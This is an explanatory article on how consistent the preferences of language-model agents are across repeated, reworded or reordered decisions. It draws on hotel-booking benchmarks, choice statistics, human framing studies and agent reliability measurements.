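# How consistent are the preferences of AI agents when decisions are repeated or reworded?

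## What does it mean for an AI agent to have consistent preferences?

An AI agent is a language model that acts over several steps using tools such as a browser, a code runner or a payment system. Its instructions rarely determine every choice it has to make, and the underlying model's preferences determine the rest. Researchers who study preference consistency want to know whether the agent makes the same choice when a request is repeated, reworded or presented with the options in a different order.

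Suppose a user asks an AI travel agent to "book a good hotel" in New York, and it finds two suitable rooms. The voco Times Square South, a three-star hotel in Hell's Kitchen, costs $148 a night and has a guest score of 8.0. The Kimpton Theta, a four-star hotel with a Times Square address, costs $281 and scores 8.2. The user hasn't specified whether the location and extra star are worth another $133, so the model's own trade-off determines what the user pays. The two rooms come from one of the 3,600 booking tasks that *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave to 28 language models. GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the cheaper room, while Phi-4 Mini and DeepSeek-R1 7B chose the more expensive one. Across all the two-hotel tasks, GPT-5.4's choices averaged $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini's averaged $393.

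Models differ from one another, but a user who relies on a single agent has the narrower concern of whether that agent would make the same trade if asked again tomorrow or in slightly different words.

### How a model arrives at a choice

A language model writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step, the model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software that runs the model draws one token from those probabilities and adds it to the text. If the model must answer with only "A" or "B", a single draw can determine the decision. If the model gives 70% to the cheap hotel and 30% to the central one, ten identical requests will produce about seven cheap bookings and three central ones, and any two runs will agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%.

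The temperature setting controls how random the draw is. At a temperature of 1, the software uses the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, it sharpens them, so 70 to 30 becomes about 84 to 16. At zero, it always takes the most likely token, so this model would book the cheap hotel every time. But so would a model that favoured the cheap hotel by only 51 to 49. Making the same choice every time at temperature zero therefore doesn't show how strong a model's preference is. Reasoning models write out intermediate thinking before they answer, so an early random draw can steer that thinking towards price or location long before the final letter appears.

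An AI agent is a model connected to a program that converts its text into actions. When an agent books a hotel, for example, the program runs the model's search query, adds the results page to the model's input and prompts it for the next step, repeating this until the model makes a booking. Each step depends on everything that came before, including incidental details such as the order in which a website listed its hotels.

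Here, a "preference" is a disposition to choose one option over another, which does not imply that the model feels or wants anything. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), a study of 20 models, defines it similarly but also requires the disposition to be stable. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) is stricter still. It treats a choice as a response to surface form, not a preference, if the choice flips when the labels change from a/b to x/y or when the options trade places. The disagreement is partly about terminology, but the looser definition is more useful for studying stability because a preference can be weak or depend on wording and still count as a preference.

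Economists also distinguish between stated and revealed preferences. A stated preference is what a model says it prefers when no action follows from the answer. A revealed preference is what its choices show when it must carry out what it chose or bear the consequences. For example, an agent states a preference when it answers "location matters more than price" and reveals one if it goes on to pay the extra $133. The experiments in *AI Revealed Preferences* measure revealed preferences, since the models had to perform the tasks they picked.

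Other researchers use the terms more loosely. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) calls a model's answer to a general question its "stated" preference and its answer in a concrete scenario its "revealed" preference. In one example, the model first says whether people put looks before money when they choose a partner. It then plays Peter, who earns $80,000 and must pick between Veronica, who earns more, and Flora, who is better looking. Neither answer leads to a real choice, so both are stated preferences in the strict sense. The hotel tests have the same limitation. Kireyev tells the model that it is booking a room, but the model replies with a letter and no booking follows. Kireyev lists testing agents that use tools over several turns as future work.

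These hotel tests are also forced choices, meaning the model must pick one of the listed options. That makes answers easy to count, but it prevents the model from asking the customer what matters more, as a good human travel agent might well do.

### Repeatability, invariance and coherence

An AI agent's preferences can be consistent in three ways. Repeatability means making the same choice when the identical prompt is run again. Invariance means making the same choice when the prompt changes in a way that should not matter, such as its wording, the order of the options or the currency of the prices. Coherence means that a single ranking of the options can describe all the agent's choices between them. Economists often express such a ranking as a utility function, which assigns each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options.

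A model can have one of these properties and lack another. Five of the 28 models Kireyev tested showed an extreme position bias, a tendency to pick an option because of its place in the list or its label. With the temperature at zero, Llama 3.2 1B chose the first-listed hotel every time and Llama 3.1 8B did so 88% of the time. Such a model appears consistent when the same question is repeated, but its choice changes when the two hotels are swapped, so whoever controls the listing order controls what the user buys. All five are small open-weight models, so they are more useful as examples of the failure than as evidence about the strongest current agents.

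A model can also have a stable preference but give different answers when a question is repeated. If it assigns a 70% probability to the cheap hotel and 30% to the alternative, whatever the wording and whichever option comes first, its individual answers will still often differ at a temperature of 1.

Checking whether preferences are coherent requires at least three options. An agent might prefer the voco to the Kimpton because it is cheaper, the Kimpton to a highly rated hotel in Queens because it is central, and the Queens hotel to the voco because of its rating. Each choice might stay the same however often the question is repeated or reworded, but together they form a preference cycle. No utility function can represent these preferences, because the voco's utility would have to be higher than itself. If the agent compares two of the hotels and then compares the winner with the third,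 it always chooses the third, so its choice depends on the order of the search.

### Consistency, correctness and context

A consistent agent is not necessarily a good one. An agent that books the most expensive room on every trip is repeatable, invariant and coherent, but most users would stop using it. Among the models that responded to the hotels' features, Kireyev found that more capable models chose more consistently, but their preferences did not lean in any common direction. Across 20 models, the amount a model would in effect pay for one extra point of guest score on a $250 room ranged from $68 to $1,071. Even the lowest figure is above the range that Kireyev assembled from studies of human bookers. Those studies measured somewhat different things, so the gap does not prove that the models overpay, but it does show that an agent's preferences can be consistent and still differ greatly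 from the customer's.

An agent with consistent preferences should still change its choice when the relevant facts change. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) gave models 240 choices between rooms at a Hong Kong hotel. Without information about the guest, Gemini 3.1 Pro weighed price against amenities such as access to the hotel club. When the prompt described the guest as a student travelling on a tight budget, the model chose the cheapest room every time. A decision maker acting for someone else ought to respond to such information, but the model may have overdone it. Reusens and colleagues point out that even a careful traveller may pay a little more for comfort when the price difference is small.

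It is not always easy to tell a relevant change from an irrelevant one. In the same study, the prompt explained that club access included breakfast and evening cocktails in the panoramic restaurant. When the researchers cut that explanation and mentioned only the access, the value that Llama 3.3 70B placed on the club fell from HK$1,874 to HK$864 a night. They took this as a sign that longer descriptions sway the model, which would let hotels manipulate it. They may be right, but the explanation also carried relevant information, since a guest who learns that breakfast comes with the club has a reason to pay more for it. A clean test of invariance needs two prompts that convey the same facts, and the researcher has to judge whether they do.

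### How consistent people are

Perfect consistency is a poor standard for models, because people fall far short of it. The best-known evidence comes from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981). In one experiment, 152 people were told that a disease would kill 600 people and were offered two programmes against it. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. A second group of 155 people read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under one, 400 people would die for certain. Under the other, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option.

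This is a framing effect, a change of choice caused by describing the same options and outcomes differently. Tversky and Kahneman compared it to the way two mountains seem to change in relative height as the viewer moves. Different people answered the two versions, so the experiment did not show any individual reversing their choice. But if the groups were alike, at least half of the people would have chosen the certain option in one version and the gamble in the other.

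Rewording a choice can also lead people to pick the worse option. This is harder to excuse than the inconsistency in the disease problem, which arguably does little harm because neither answer is wrong. Starmer (2000) gives an example from later work by Tversky and Kahneman, in which 88 people chose between two lotteries that paid out according to the colour of a marble. One lottery was at least as good as the other for every colour and better for some, and all 88 chose it. The experimenters then merged colours that paid the same prize, which left every amount and every chance unchanged but hid which lottery was better. This time 58% chose the worse lottery.

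A researcher can give the same model both versions of a decision in separate sessions, so that it has no memory of its earlier answer. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *Framing Matters* with moral, medical, legal and personal decisions, and found that reframing the same facts flipped the models' choices 28.6% of the time on average. Neutral paraphrases also flipped choices, at average rates between 11% and 23% depending on the model and the kind of test. Much of the 28.6% may therefore reflect general inconsistency rather than the effect of framing.

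People also rank the same options differently depending on whether they choose between them or put a price on them. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, had 173 students choose between pairs of imaginary bets of roughly equal average value. In one pair, the safe bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4, and the long shot a 33% chance of winning $16. About an hour later, the students named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of the 173 students, 127 (73%) set a higher price on the long shot in every case where they had earlier chosen the safe bet. Reversals also occurred among 14 students who played for real money.

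Taken at face value, a preference reversal implies that a person's preferences form a cycle. Someone who prices the long shot at $6 and the safe bet at $4 should prefer the long shot to $5 in cash, and the $5 to the safe bet, yet the same person chooses the safe bet over the long shot. Lichtenstein and Slovic argued that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards, but have no such starting point when they choose directly between the bets. Loomes and Li note that researchers have replicated the effect many times, and mention that it may also arise because people's preferences are imprecise to begin with.

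Imprecision would also help explain why people change their answers when the same question is repeated. In a 1989 experiment with business students, Camerer repeated one pair of gambles for each participant, and 31.6% of 348 reversed their choice. Only 13.3% did so when the repeat came straight after the original, but that group had just 30 people. *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value* (Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn, 2024) found that people made the same choice 80.7% of the time in one experiment and 76.0% in another, compared with 89.8% in an earlier study by the economist John Hey.

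Practice made participants in Spicer and colleagues' experiments choose more consistently, but it did not make them more likely to choose the gamble with the higher average payoff. In the first experiment, they chose that gamble less often over time and increasingly followed a simpler rule of choosing whichever option had the smaller chance of the worst outcome.

When people faced the same risky choice again, they chose the same option roughly two thirds to nine tenths of the time. This range is only a rough benchmark for models. Many of the gambles were close to a tie, so switching made little difference, and in the first experiment by Spicer and colleagues, people chose more consistently when the options differed more in value. People may also repeat a choice because they remember making it a minute earlier, which a model that starts afresh each time can't do, though at temperature zero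 its answers to the same prompt should barely vary.

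## How is a model's preference measured, and how is a real change told from noise?

Researchers measure a model's preference by estimating how likely it is to make each choice. Most studies follow a similar procedure and use statistics that psychologists and economists developed to explain why human choices vary.

### The standard procedure

Researchers pair up options from a list and make the model choose one from each pair. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, set a pattern that several later studies have followed. They used 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They labelled two outcomes A and B, asked the model which it would prefer and told it to reply with only the letter. They then swapped the outcomes, asked again and pooled the answers from both orders. Because 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they asked only about the pairs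 that a program selected as likely to be most informative.

With a shorter list, a researcher can test every pair. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, gave seven models lists of 50 items, including jokes and US cities. Each list makes 1,225 pairs. They asked about each pair several times in each combination of four wordings and two orders. Ten answers per combination would make 80 per pair and 98,000 per list. They also labelled the options with random letters, because a model may favour "A" wherever it appears. A program then read the chosen letter from each reply and discarded any reply that named neither option.

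For an open-weight model, a researcher can read the probabilities of "A" and "B" directly from a single run instead of counting repeated answers. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, did this for choices between investment portfolios. Where a company hid its model's probabilities, they asked each question 20 to 50 times. Reasoning models usually require repetition too, because the probabilities at the final letter don't reflect the randomness in the reasoning before it.

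### Why choice probabilities resemble an economic model

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. Suppose "A" has score a, "B" has score b, and no other token has any real chance. The softmax rule turns the scores into probabilities, where T is the temperature:

P(A) = exp(a/T) / [exp(a/T) + exp(b/T)]

Dividing by P(B) and taking the natural logarithm gives a simpler form:

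ln [P(A) / P(B)] = (a − b) / T

The left-hand side is the log-odds of choosing A. It is zero when A has a 50% chance, ln 3 (about 1.1) at 75% and ln 9 (about 2.2) at 90%. Halving the temperature doubles the log-odds, so a 70 to 30 split at a temperature of 1 becomes about 84 to 16 at 0.5.

Economists use the same formula to model people's choices. In a random utility model, each option has a fixed utility plus a random amount that varies from one occasion to the next, and the person picks the option with the highest total. Buchanan and Foster prove that the softmax rule is a random utility model in which the random amount is T times a draw from the Gumbel distribution, where the chance of a value below x is exp(−exp(−x)).

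The proof is short for two options. If A's random draw is x, A wins when B's draw is below x + (a − b)/T, which has probability exp(−exp(−x − (a − b)/T)). The overall probability that A wins is the integral of this times the Gumbel density, exp(−x) exp(−exp(−x)), over all values of x. Substituting t = exp(−x) gives the integral of exp(−Kt) from zero to infinity, where K = 1 + exp((b − a)/T). This equals 1/K, which is the softmax formula for P(A).

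This result holds for any single prompt, even if the model always picks the first option. The hotel listed first then gets the high score, whichever hotel it is. The mathematics therefore can't establish that a model has a preference that carries over from one prompt to another, so an experiment is needed to test for one.

Under this formula, a single pair of options can't show whether a preference has weakened or the choice has become noisier, because A's share depends only on the ratio of the score gap to the temperature. If that share falls from 90% to 75%, its log-odds have halved, which could mean that the score gap halved or that the temperature doubled. But a higher temperature can only move the share towards 50%, so if A's share falls to 30%, the model's ranking of the two options must have changed.

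### Separating preference from position

Researchers often use the Bradley-Terry model (1952) to turn many pairwise choices into one ranking. It gives each option a score and sets the log-odds of choosing one option over another equal to the difference between their scores. Mazeika and colleagues used a related model, based on the psychologist Louis Thurstone's work from 1927, in which the random part of utility follows a normal distribution. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (Autenrieth, 2026) applies Thurstone's approach to questions of educational theory.

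A position term can be added to the Bradley-Terry model. If s(A) and s(B) are the scores and k is the advantage of coming first, then:

ln [P(A) / P(B)] = s(A) − s(B) + k, when A comes first

ln [P(A) / P(B)] = s(A) − s(B) − k, when A comes second

Suppose a model chooses hotel A 90% of the time when A comes first and 50% of the time when it comes second. The log-odds of choosing A are then ln 9 and 0. Half their sum is the preference for hotel A, ln 3, and half their difference is the position effect, also ln 3. Without the position effect, the odds in favour of A would be 3 to 1, so the model would choose it 75% of the time.

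Averaging 90% and 50% gives 70%, which is below the corrected 75%. Percentages have little room to rise near 100%, so first place adds less to A's share than second place takes away. The error grows with the position effect. If the preference stayed at ln 3 but the position effect rose to ln 27, the model would choose A about 99% of the time in first place and 10% in second. The average would be 54%, which looks like near-indifference, although the corrected preference would still be 75%. Averaging still identifies the favoured option, but it understates the strength of the preference. The correction assumes that first place raises the log-odds of choosing either hotel by the same amount.

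*AI Revealed Preferences* used a Bradley-Terry model with a position term and found large position effects in several of the 20 AI models it tested. It also penalised extreme scores. Without a limit like this, an option that won every comparison would get an infinite score.

A fitted ranking is useful only if it predicts choices that weren't used to fit it. Suppose a model picks the voco over the Kimpton 75% of the time, and the Kimpton over the hotel in Queens 75% of the time. Each gap in scores is ln 3, so the gap between the voco and the Queens hotel should be 2 ln 3, or ln 9, and the model should pick the voco 90% of the time. If it usually picks the Queens hotel instead, a single set of scores describes its choices poorly. Chawla and colleagues tested for this by removing every answer about a fifth of the pairs, fitting the scores to the rest and predicting the missing choices. Zhou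 and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, required their fitted rankings to predict more than 85% of held-out choices correctly, and all 28 passed.

Even a preference cycle may arise by chance, particularly when several of the choices are close to 50%. Chawla and colleagues therefore worked out how much inconsistency noise could produce. If a model has one ranking and the same kind of independent noise affects every option, its choices should follow a rule. For example, a model that picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. They measured how far the real choices fell short of this rule, then simulated 1,000 sets of choices from the best-fitting single ranking. For nearly every model and task, the real shortfall was larger than noise could explain. This was still true when they compared only answers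 to the same wording in the same order, so mixing different prompts had not caused the result.

### Telling a shift from chance

Suppose a model chooses A in 14 of 20 runs under one wording and 8 of 20 under another. The shares are 0.70 and 0.40, a difference of 0.30. Each share has a sampling variance of p(1 − p)/n, so the standard error of the difference is:

√(0.70 × 0.30/20 + 0.40 × 0.60/20) = √0.0225 = 0.15

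The difference is two standard errors, which is borderline evidence of a shift. An approximate 95% confidence interval runs from just above zero to 0.59, so the wording might have had almost no effect or a very large one. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples better, gives about an 11% chance of a difference at least this large in either direction if the wording had no effect. With 80 runs of each wording and the same shares, the standard error would halve to 0.075 and the evidence would be strong.

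A researcher who tests 100 decisions, and counts a shift as real whenever chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time, should expect about five false positives if wording has no effect. More runs also don't make up for too few wordings. Running two prompts 1,000 times each can show that they produce different choices, but it gives little evidence of how the model would respond to a third wording.

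In studies that ask each version only once, random variation can also look like an effect of wording. In the hotel example, where the model picks one hotel 70% of the time and the other 30%, two runs of the same prompt disagree 42% of the time, so a flip rate that high could appear even if the wording had no effect. Researchers can measure this baseline by running the identical prompt twice and counting how often the answer changes. Only flips beyond that rate are evidence of a wording effect. At temperature zero the baseline should be close to zero, but a shift in an option's probability from 51% to 49% is enough to reverse the answer.

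A model's choice flips most easily when the model is close to indifferent between the options. If a new wording triples the odds of choosing B, a model that previously chose A half the time will choose it 25% of the time, while a model that chose A 95% of the time will still choose it 86% of the time. In Buchanan and Foster's tests of open-weight models, position alone decided none of the choices when one portfolio was better on both risk and return, but 42% when the two were about equally attractive to the model.

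A flip rate therefore depends heavily on which options the researcher chose to compare. Two studies can report very different rates for the same model because one used closer pairs, so it helps to report the change in log-odds as well. Flips between close options can still be harmful. For example, a flip between the voco and the Kimpton changes the customer's bill by $133.

### What a forced choice hides

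A model that picks A and B equally often may be indifferent, may always pick the first option, or may lean towards A under one wording and B under another. Counting choices separately for each order and wording can distinguish these cases. The counts can't show whether the model is indifferent or treats the answer as depending on something missing from the prompt. An agent choosing between two hotels can book either in the first case but should ask the user in the second.

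Models often pick neither option when they don't have to choose. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) let 24 models answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" when comparing abstract values, and they did so between 48% and 100% of the time.

Some models refuse to choose, or write that they are picking at random, especially in hard moral cases. Chawla and colleagues allow for this by adding a coin-flip term, c, to the Bradley-Terry model:

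P(A) = c/2 + (1 − c) × (the Bradley-Terry probability of A)

If the model chooses between A and B at random in 20% of cases, even an overwhelming preference for A can't raise A's share above 90%. Without the extra term, the fit would underestimate that preference. The term doesn't correct for refusals that the program has already discarded. If a model mostly refuses when it would otherwise have picked B, discarding those replies makes the preference for A look stronger than it is.

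### Checking that two prompts mean the same thing

The simplest way to give the model the same information in every version is to build all the versions from one table of facts, which also lets anyone compare them line by line. Buchanan and Foster wrote their portfolio question in three ways, including a compact list, and put the same returns and risks in each.

Framing tests are harder to check. In the disease problem, "200 people will be saved" means the same as "400 people will die" only if the reader assumes that everyone else dies. A model that takes the first sentence to mean "at least 200" has a good reason to answer the two versions differently. One way to check is to ask the model, in a separate session, how many people live and die under each version.

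Instructions can also contain more information than they seem to. Chawla and colleagues told the model that it was a professional comedian in only two of the four prompts they used for jokes. They treat all four as equivalent, but a comedian might reasonably find different jokes funny. Their finding about cycles doesn't depend on the prompts being equivalent, since it also held within each prompt.

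An invariance test also needs a comparison in which the choice should change. A model that always picks the first option will pass any test that rewords the question without reordering the options. If a researcher raises the price of the first hotel listed to $1,000 and the model still books it, the model's consistency across rewordings is very little evidence of a preference for that hotel.

### Estimating preferences and decision errors together

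The Bradley-Terry model treats departures from a ranking as random, but an agent that acts over several steps can depart from its preferences in systematic ways. It might plan only one step ahead or repeat its last action. A researcher who ignores these habits could mistake poor planning for selfishness. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, October 2026) proposes a way to estimate an agent's preferences and these habits together.

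Three models each played three games of one to five rounds with a scripted partner, whose rule was given in the prompt. In each round, the model received ten tokens and chose a number from 0 to 10. In the first game, the number was a contribution that lowered the model's own earnings but raised the two players' combined earnings. In the second, it was a contribution toward preventing a shared loss. In the third, it was the amount the model took from a shared resource that could run out. The choices also affected an environmental outcome, which was counted separately from tokens.

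The method describes preferences by the weight a model gives to its own earnings, its partner's earnings, the gap between them and the environment. It then estimates five features of how the model decides: how closely its choices follow those weights, how much it discounts later rounds, how often it plans only one round ahead, how strongly it tends to repeat its last action and how often it picks at random. The combined rule is:

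P(action) = (1 − e) × [(1 − w) × P(full planning) + w × P(one-round planning)] + e/11

Here e is the rate of random picks among the 11 possible actions, and w is the chance of planning only one round ahead. The two planning probabilities depend on the other three features. The method searches for every combination of preferences and habits that fits the choices well. If selfishness and short planning explain a low contribution equally well, both explanations remain possible, and the estimate of selfishness becomes less certain.

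For each game, the researchers ran 400 scenarios once and another 100 scenarios ten times. The repeats helped measure noise, while the single runs covered a wider range of situations. The joint method predicted choices in unseen scenarios better than a version that assumed near-perfect planning. It also beat a version that assumed the models had exactly the preferences their instructions described, even when that version could adjust for decision habits.

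The estimates carried over fairly well from one game to another, but less well from one-off choices to games. In 15 sets of one-off choices of the kind economists use to measure preferences, models without special instructions valued their partner's earnings about as much as their own, but in every game they gave those earnings almost no weight. Poor planning can't fully explain the gap, because the gap remained in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan.

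Researchers can therefore use the method to test whether a change in behaviour reflects different preferences or different decision habits, though it can't always give a firm answer. When Abels and colleagues told models to care only about the environment, the estimated environmental weight averaged 0.99 in the shared-loss game but 0.42 in the shared-resource game. The instruction may have affected the models differently in the two games, or the method may have described one game less well. The researchers acknowledge that their method does not guarantee a unique separation between preferences and errors. They also used only one wording for each game and each set of instructions, so it is still unknown whether rewording would change the estimated preferences, the estimated habits or both.

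## Does a model choose the same way when the same decision is repeated?

AI agents often behave differently from one run to the next when given the same prompt, even at temperature zero. But most of the evidence concerns whether an agent completes a task and which steps it takes, rather than what it prefers. If a user asks for "a good hotel", an agent that books one good hotel on Monday and a different one on Tuesday has completed the task both times, even though its choice changed. Another agent might prefer the same hotel every time but fail to book it because it enters the wrong date. Of the four main studies, only an experiment on waiting for a reward directly repeats a choice between two permitted options.

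### Why identical prompts give different results

Random sampling can make two runs choose different tokens at any point. Setting the temperature to zero removes this randomness, but small differences in arithmetic remain. Computers round numbers to a fixed number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, a machine that kept three digits would add 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right and get 100, because it would round 100.4 down after each addition. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 100.8 and round up to 101.

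A language model's scores come from a vast number of such sums. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists this rounding as one cause of variation at temperature zero, along with server load and the way the chip schedules its parallel work. A server processes many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions, so an agent's answer may depend slightly on how many other people are using the same server.

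These differences can change which token the model picks only when two tokens have almost the same score, but agents write a lot of text. If one token in 10,000 were close enough to a tie to flip, a run of 5,000 tokens would have about a 39% chance of at least one flip, after which the model would continue from different text.

Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran search agents five times on each of 20 questions at temperature zero, a setting that adds no deliberate randomness. Agents using Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro took the same sequence of actions in all five runs of each question. GPT-5 averaged 1.4 distinct sequences per question and Llama 3.1 70B averaged 2.3. At a temperature of 0.7 all four models varied, with averages from 1.6 for GPT-5 to 3.3 for Llama. The sample is small, but Llama produced more than half as many sequences beyond the first at temperature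 zero as it did at 0.7.

The temperature setting doesn't always predict how much a model's choices will vary, either. At a temperature of 0.7, Gemini 3 Pro repeated the same actions in more than 99% of runs until Mehta changed a second sampling setting. Many reasoning models don't let users set a temperature.

### How one difference spreads through a task

Suppose two runs of an agent have a 95% chance of matching at each step, provided they have matched so far. The chance that they still match after 20 steps is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Once they diverge, the agent has different information in each run, so later steps are likely to differ too.

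In the hotel example, one run might search for "hotels near Times Square" and another for "affordable hotels in Manhattan", and the voco might appear in only one set of results. Both runs could then weigh price against location in the same way and still book different rooms. Different bookings are therefore weak evidence of different preferences unless both runs chose from the same list.

In a larger experiment, Mehta looked for the step at which runs diverged. Agents using each of the same four models answered 200 questions ten times, for a total of 8,000 runs, at a temperature of 0.7. They could search for article titles, open an article or give an answer. With Llama, the runs had diverged by the second step on 50.5% of the questions, compared with 4% to 6% for Claude and GPT-5. Mehta concludes that the first search query largely determines the rest of the run. Questions that took more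 steps also tended to produce a greater number of different sequences, as expected from the arithmetic above.

In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) found that models using office tools such as email and calendars tended to diverge early when they repeated a task. Six models attempted 19 tasks ten times each, for 1,140 runs, at a temperature of 1. Yagubyan simulated the tools so that the same input always gave the same output, and any difference between runs therefore began with the model. When two runs diverged, they did so within the first two steps 60% of the time. But even the hardest tasks took only about three tool calls on average, which left little room to diverge later.

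### Repeating a result

Most tests of agents score each run as a success or a failure. A strict measure, pass^k, counts a task only if the agent succeeds in all k runs, while the more lenient pass@k counts it if the agent succeeds in at least one. If an agent completes a task with probability p and its runs are independent, its chance of succeeding in all k runs is pᵏ.

As Mehta notes, GPT-4o completed 60% of tasks on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, when each task was run once, but only 25% when it had to succeed in all eight runs of a task. The eight-run score would have been 1.7% (0.6⁸) if GPT-4o had a 60% chance of success on every task, and 60% if it always succeeded on 60% of the tasks and always failed on the rest. The actual score lies between these, so GPT-4o evidently succeeded reliably on some tasks and only sometimes on others.

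Running each task only once hides this difference and can also rank models in the wrong order. Mehta repeatedly picked one run per question at random from the search experiment and ranked the four models on those runs. The ranking differed from the one based on all the runs 29.3% of the time.

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 questions from GAIA, which require browsing the web, doing calculations and reading files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, such as changing a booking. They excluded 24 other airline tasks in which other researchers had found errors. Each agent attempted each task five times.

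The researchers calculated twelve measures in four groups. Consistency covers whether an agent repeats its results, steps and use of resources. Robustness covers whether it copes with tool failures, changed data formats and paraphrased instructions. Predictability covers whether its stated confidence matches its success. Safety covers how often and how badly it breaks rules. The overall reliability score averages the first three groups. The researchers report safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster.

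For a task on which the agent succeeds in a share p of its runs, the outcome score is:

(2p − 1)²

The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. A 90% success rate gives (1.8 − 1)², or 0.64, and so does a 10% success rate. If the success rate is p, two independent runs have the same result with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals (1 + score)/2. A score of 0.64 therefore means that two runs agree 82% of the time.

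With only five runs, the average score is higher than the formula gives, because chance alone often makes the results lopsided. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time, at random. Of the 32 equally likely sequences of five results, two are all successes or all failures and score 1. Ten have one result that differs from the other four and score 0.36, and the remaining 20 split three to two and score 0.04. The average is (2 × 1 + 10 × 0.36 + 20 × 0.04)/32, or 0.2, although the true score is zero. In general, the average over K runs is (2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K.

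| True success rate | True score | Average score from five runs | Chance that two runs agree | Chance that all five succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 0.64 | 0.71 | 82% | 59% |
| 80% | 0.36 | 0.49 | 68% | 33% |
| 70% | 0.16 | 0.33 | 58% | 17% |
| 50% | 0.00 | 0.20 | 50% | 3% |

An earlier version of the study made agents look less consistent than they were. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the original formula overestimated the variation between runs, so a task scored zero unless all five runs had the same result. The final version uses the corrected formula above.

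On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the corrected outcome scores range from 0.58 to 0.84. Allowing for the five-run effect, two runs of the same agent agreed on about 74% of the questions at the low end and 90% at the high end. The scores had little to do with accuracy. The least accurate agent, which answered 12.9% of the questions correctly, scored 0.84 mainly because it kept failing. Three agents with accuracies between 68% and 80% got the same score.

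Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of model releases, but overall reliability improved only a little. It improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Even on τ-bench, consistency can improve less than accuracy. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page lists an accuracy of 60.3% and an outcome score of 0.795, while its *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page lists 79.5% and 0.829. Accuracy rose by 19 points, but agreement between two runs rose only from about 87% to 89%, which could easily be chance with 26 tasks.

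Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a problem and so vary more between runs. That is plausible, but other things can change a result even if the model's own tendencies stay the same. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could but had to leave reasoning models at their default settings. GAIA agents also browse a changing web, and in the airline tasks a simulated customer replies to the agent.

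### Repeating the steps

Agents can reach the same result through different sequences of actions. Rabanser and colleagues compared these sequences using two scores. One compares how often each kind of action occurs, and the other compares the order of the actions by counting the edits needed to turn one sequence into the other. Suppose an agent searches, opens a page, searches again and calculates in one run, but searches twice, opens a page and calculates in another. The first score is 1 because the mix of actions is identical. The order score is 0.5 because turning one four-action sequence into the other takes two edits.

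All 15 agents repeated their mix of actions more consistently than the order. On GAIA, scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.90 for the mix and from 0.53 to 0.79 for the order. GPT-5.5, which has its own results on Princeton's *Agent* page, came last on both. The researchers call the gap between mix and order "what but not when" and take it as a sign of weak planning. Part of the gap comes from the measures, since two runs with the same order must have the same mix, but runs with the same mix can differ in order. Some changes of order are also harmless. For example, an agent that needs the weather in two cities can check either one first.

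Resource use also varied. The resource score, which falls as costs, running times and numbers of calls become more variable, ranged from 0.54 to 0.77 on the GAIA benchmark. A score of 0.74 corresponds to a typical spread of about 30% around the mean when the same request is repeated.

Models tend to be less accurate on questions where their actions vary more between runs. In Mehta's search experiment, Claude averaged 2.3 distinct sequences of actions over ten runs of the same question, GPT-5 averaged 2.4, Gemini 3.2 and Llama 4.2. Accuracy was between 82% and 87% when a model used at most two sequences for a question, and between 41% and 65% when it used four or more. Mehta also measured how much the number of steps varied on 50 software-repair tasks, and the models ranked in the same order of consistency.

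Hard questions could explain much of this, because agents both try more routes and make more mistakes on them. After adjusting for difficulty, Mehta found a correlation between the number of sequences and accuracy of −0.49 for Gemini, −0.16 for both GPT-5 and Llama, and 0.01 for Claude. Varied behaviour is therefore a useful warning sign of errors for some models, but the correlation doesn't show that inconsistency causes them.

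Yagubyan measured consistency separately for the tools an agent calls and for the arguments, which are the details it enters into those tools. The average similarity between two runs was 0.87 for the sequence of tools and 0.69 for the arguments. The argument score also drops when two runs call different tools at the same step, so it partly reflects differences in tools. In the half of the results with more similar tool sequences, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% in the other half. Argument similarity had no clear relationship with correctness, and Yagubyan concludes that variation in arguments is harmless.

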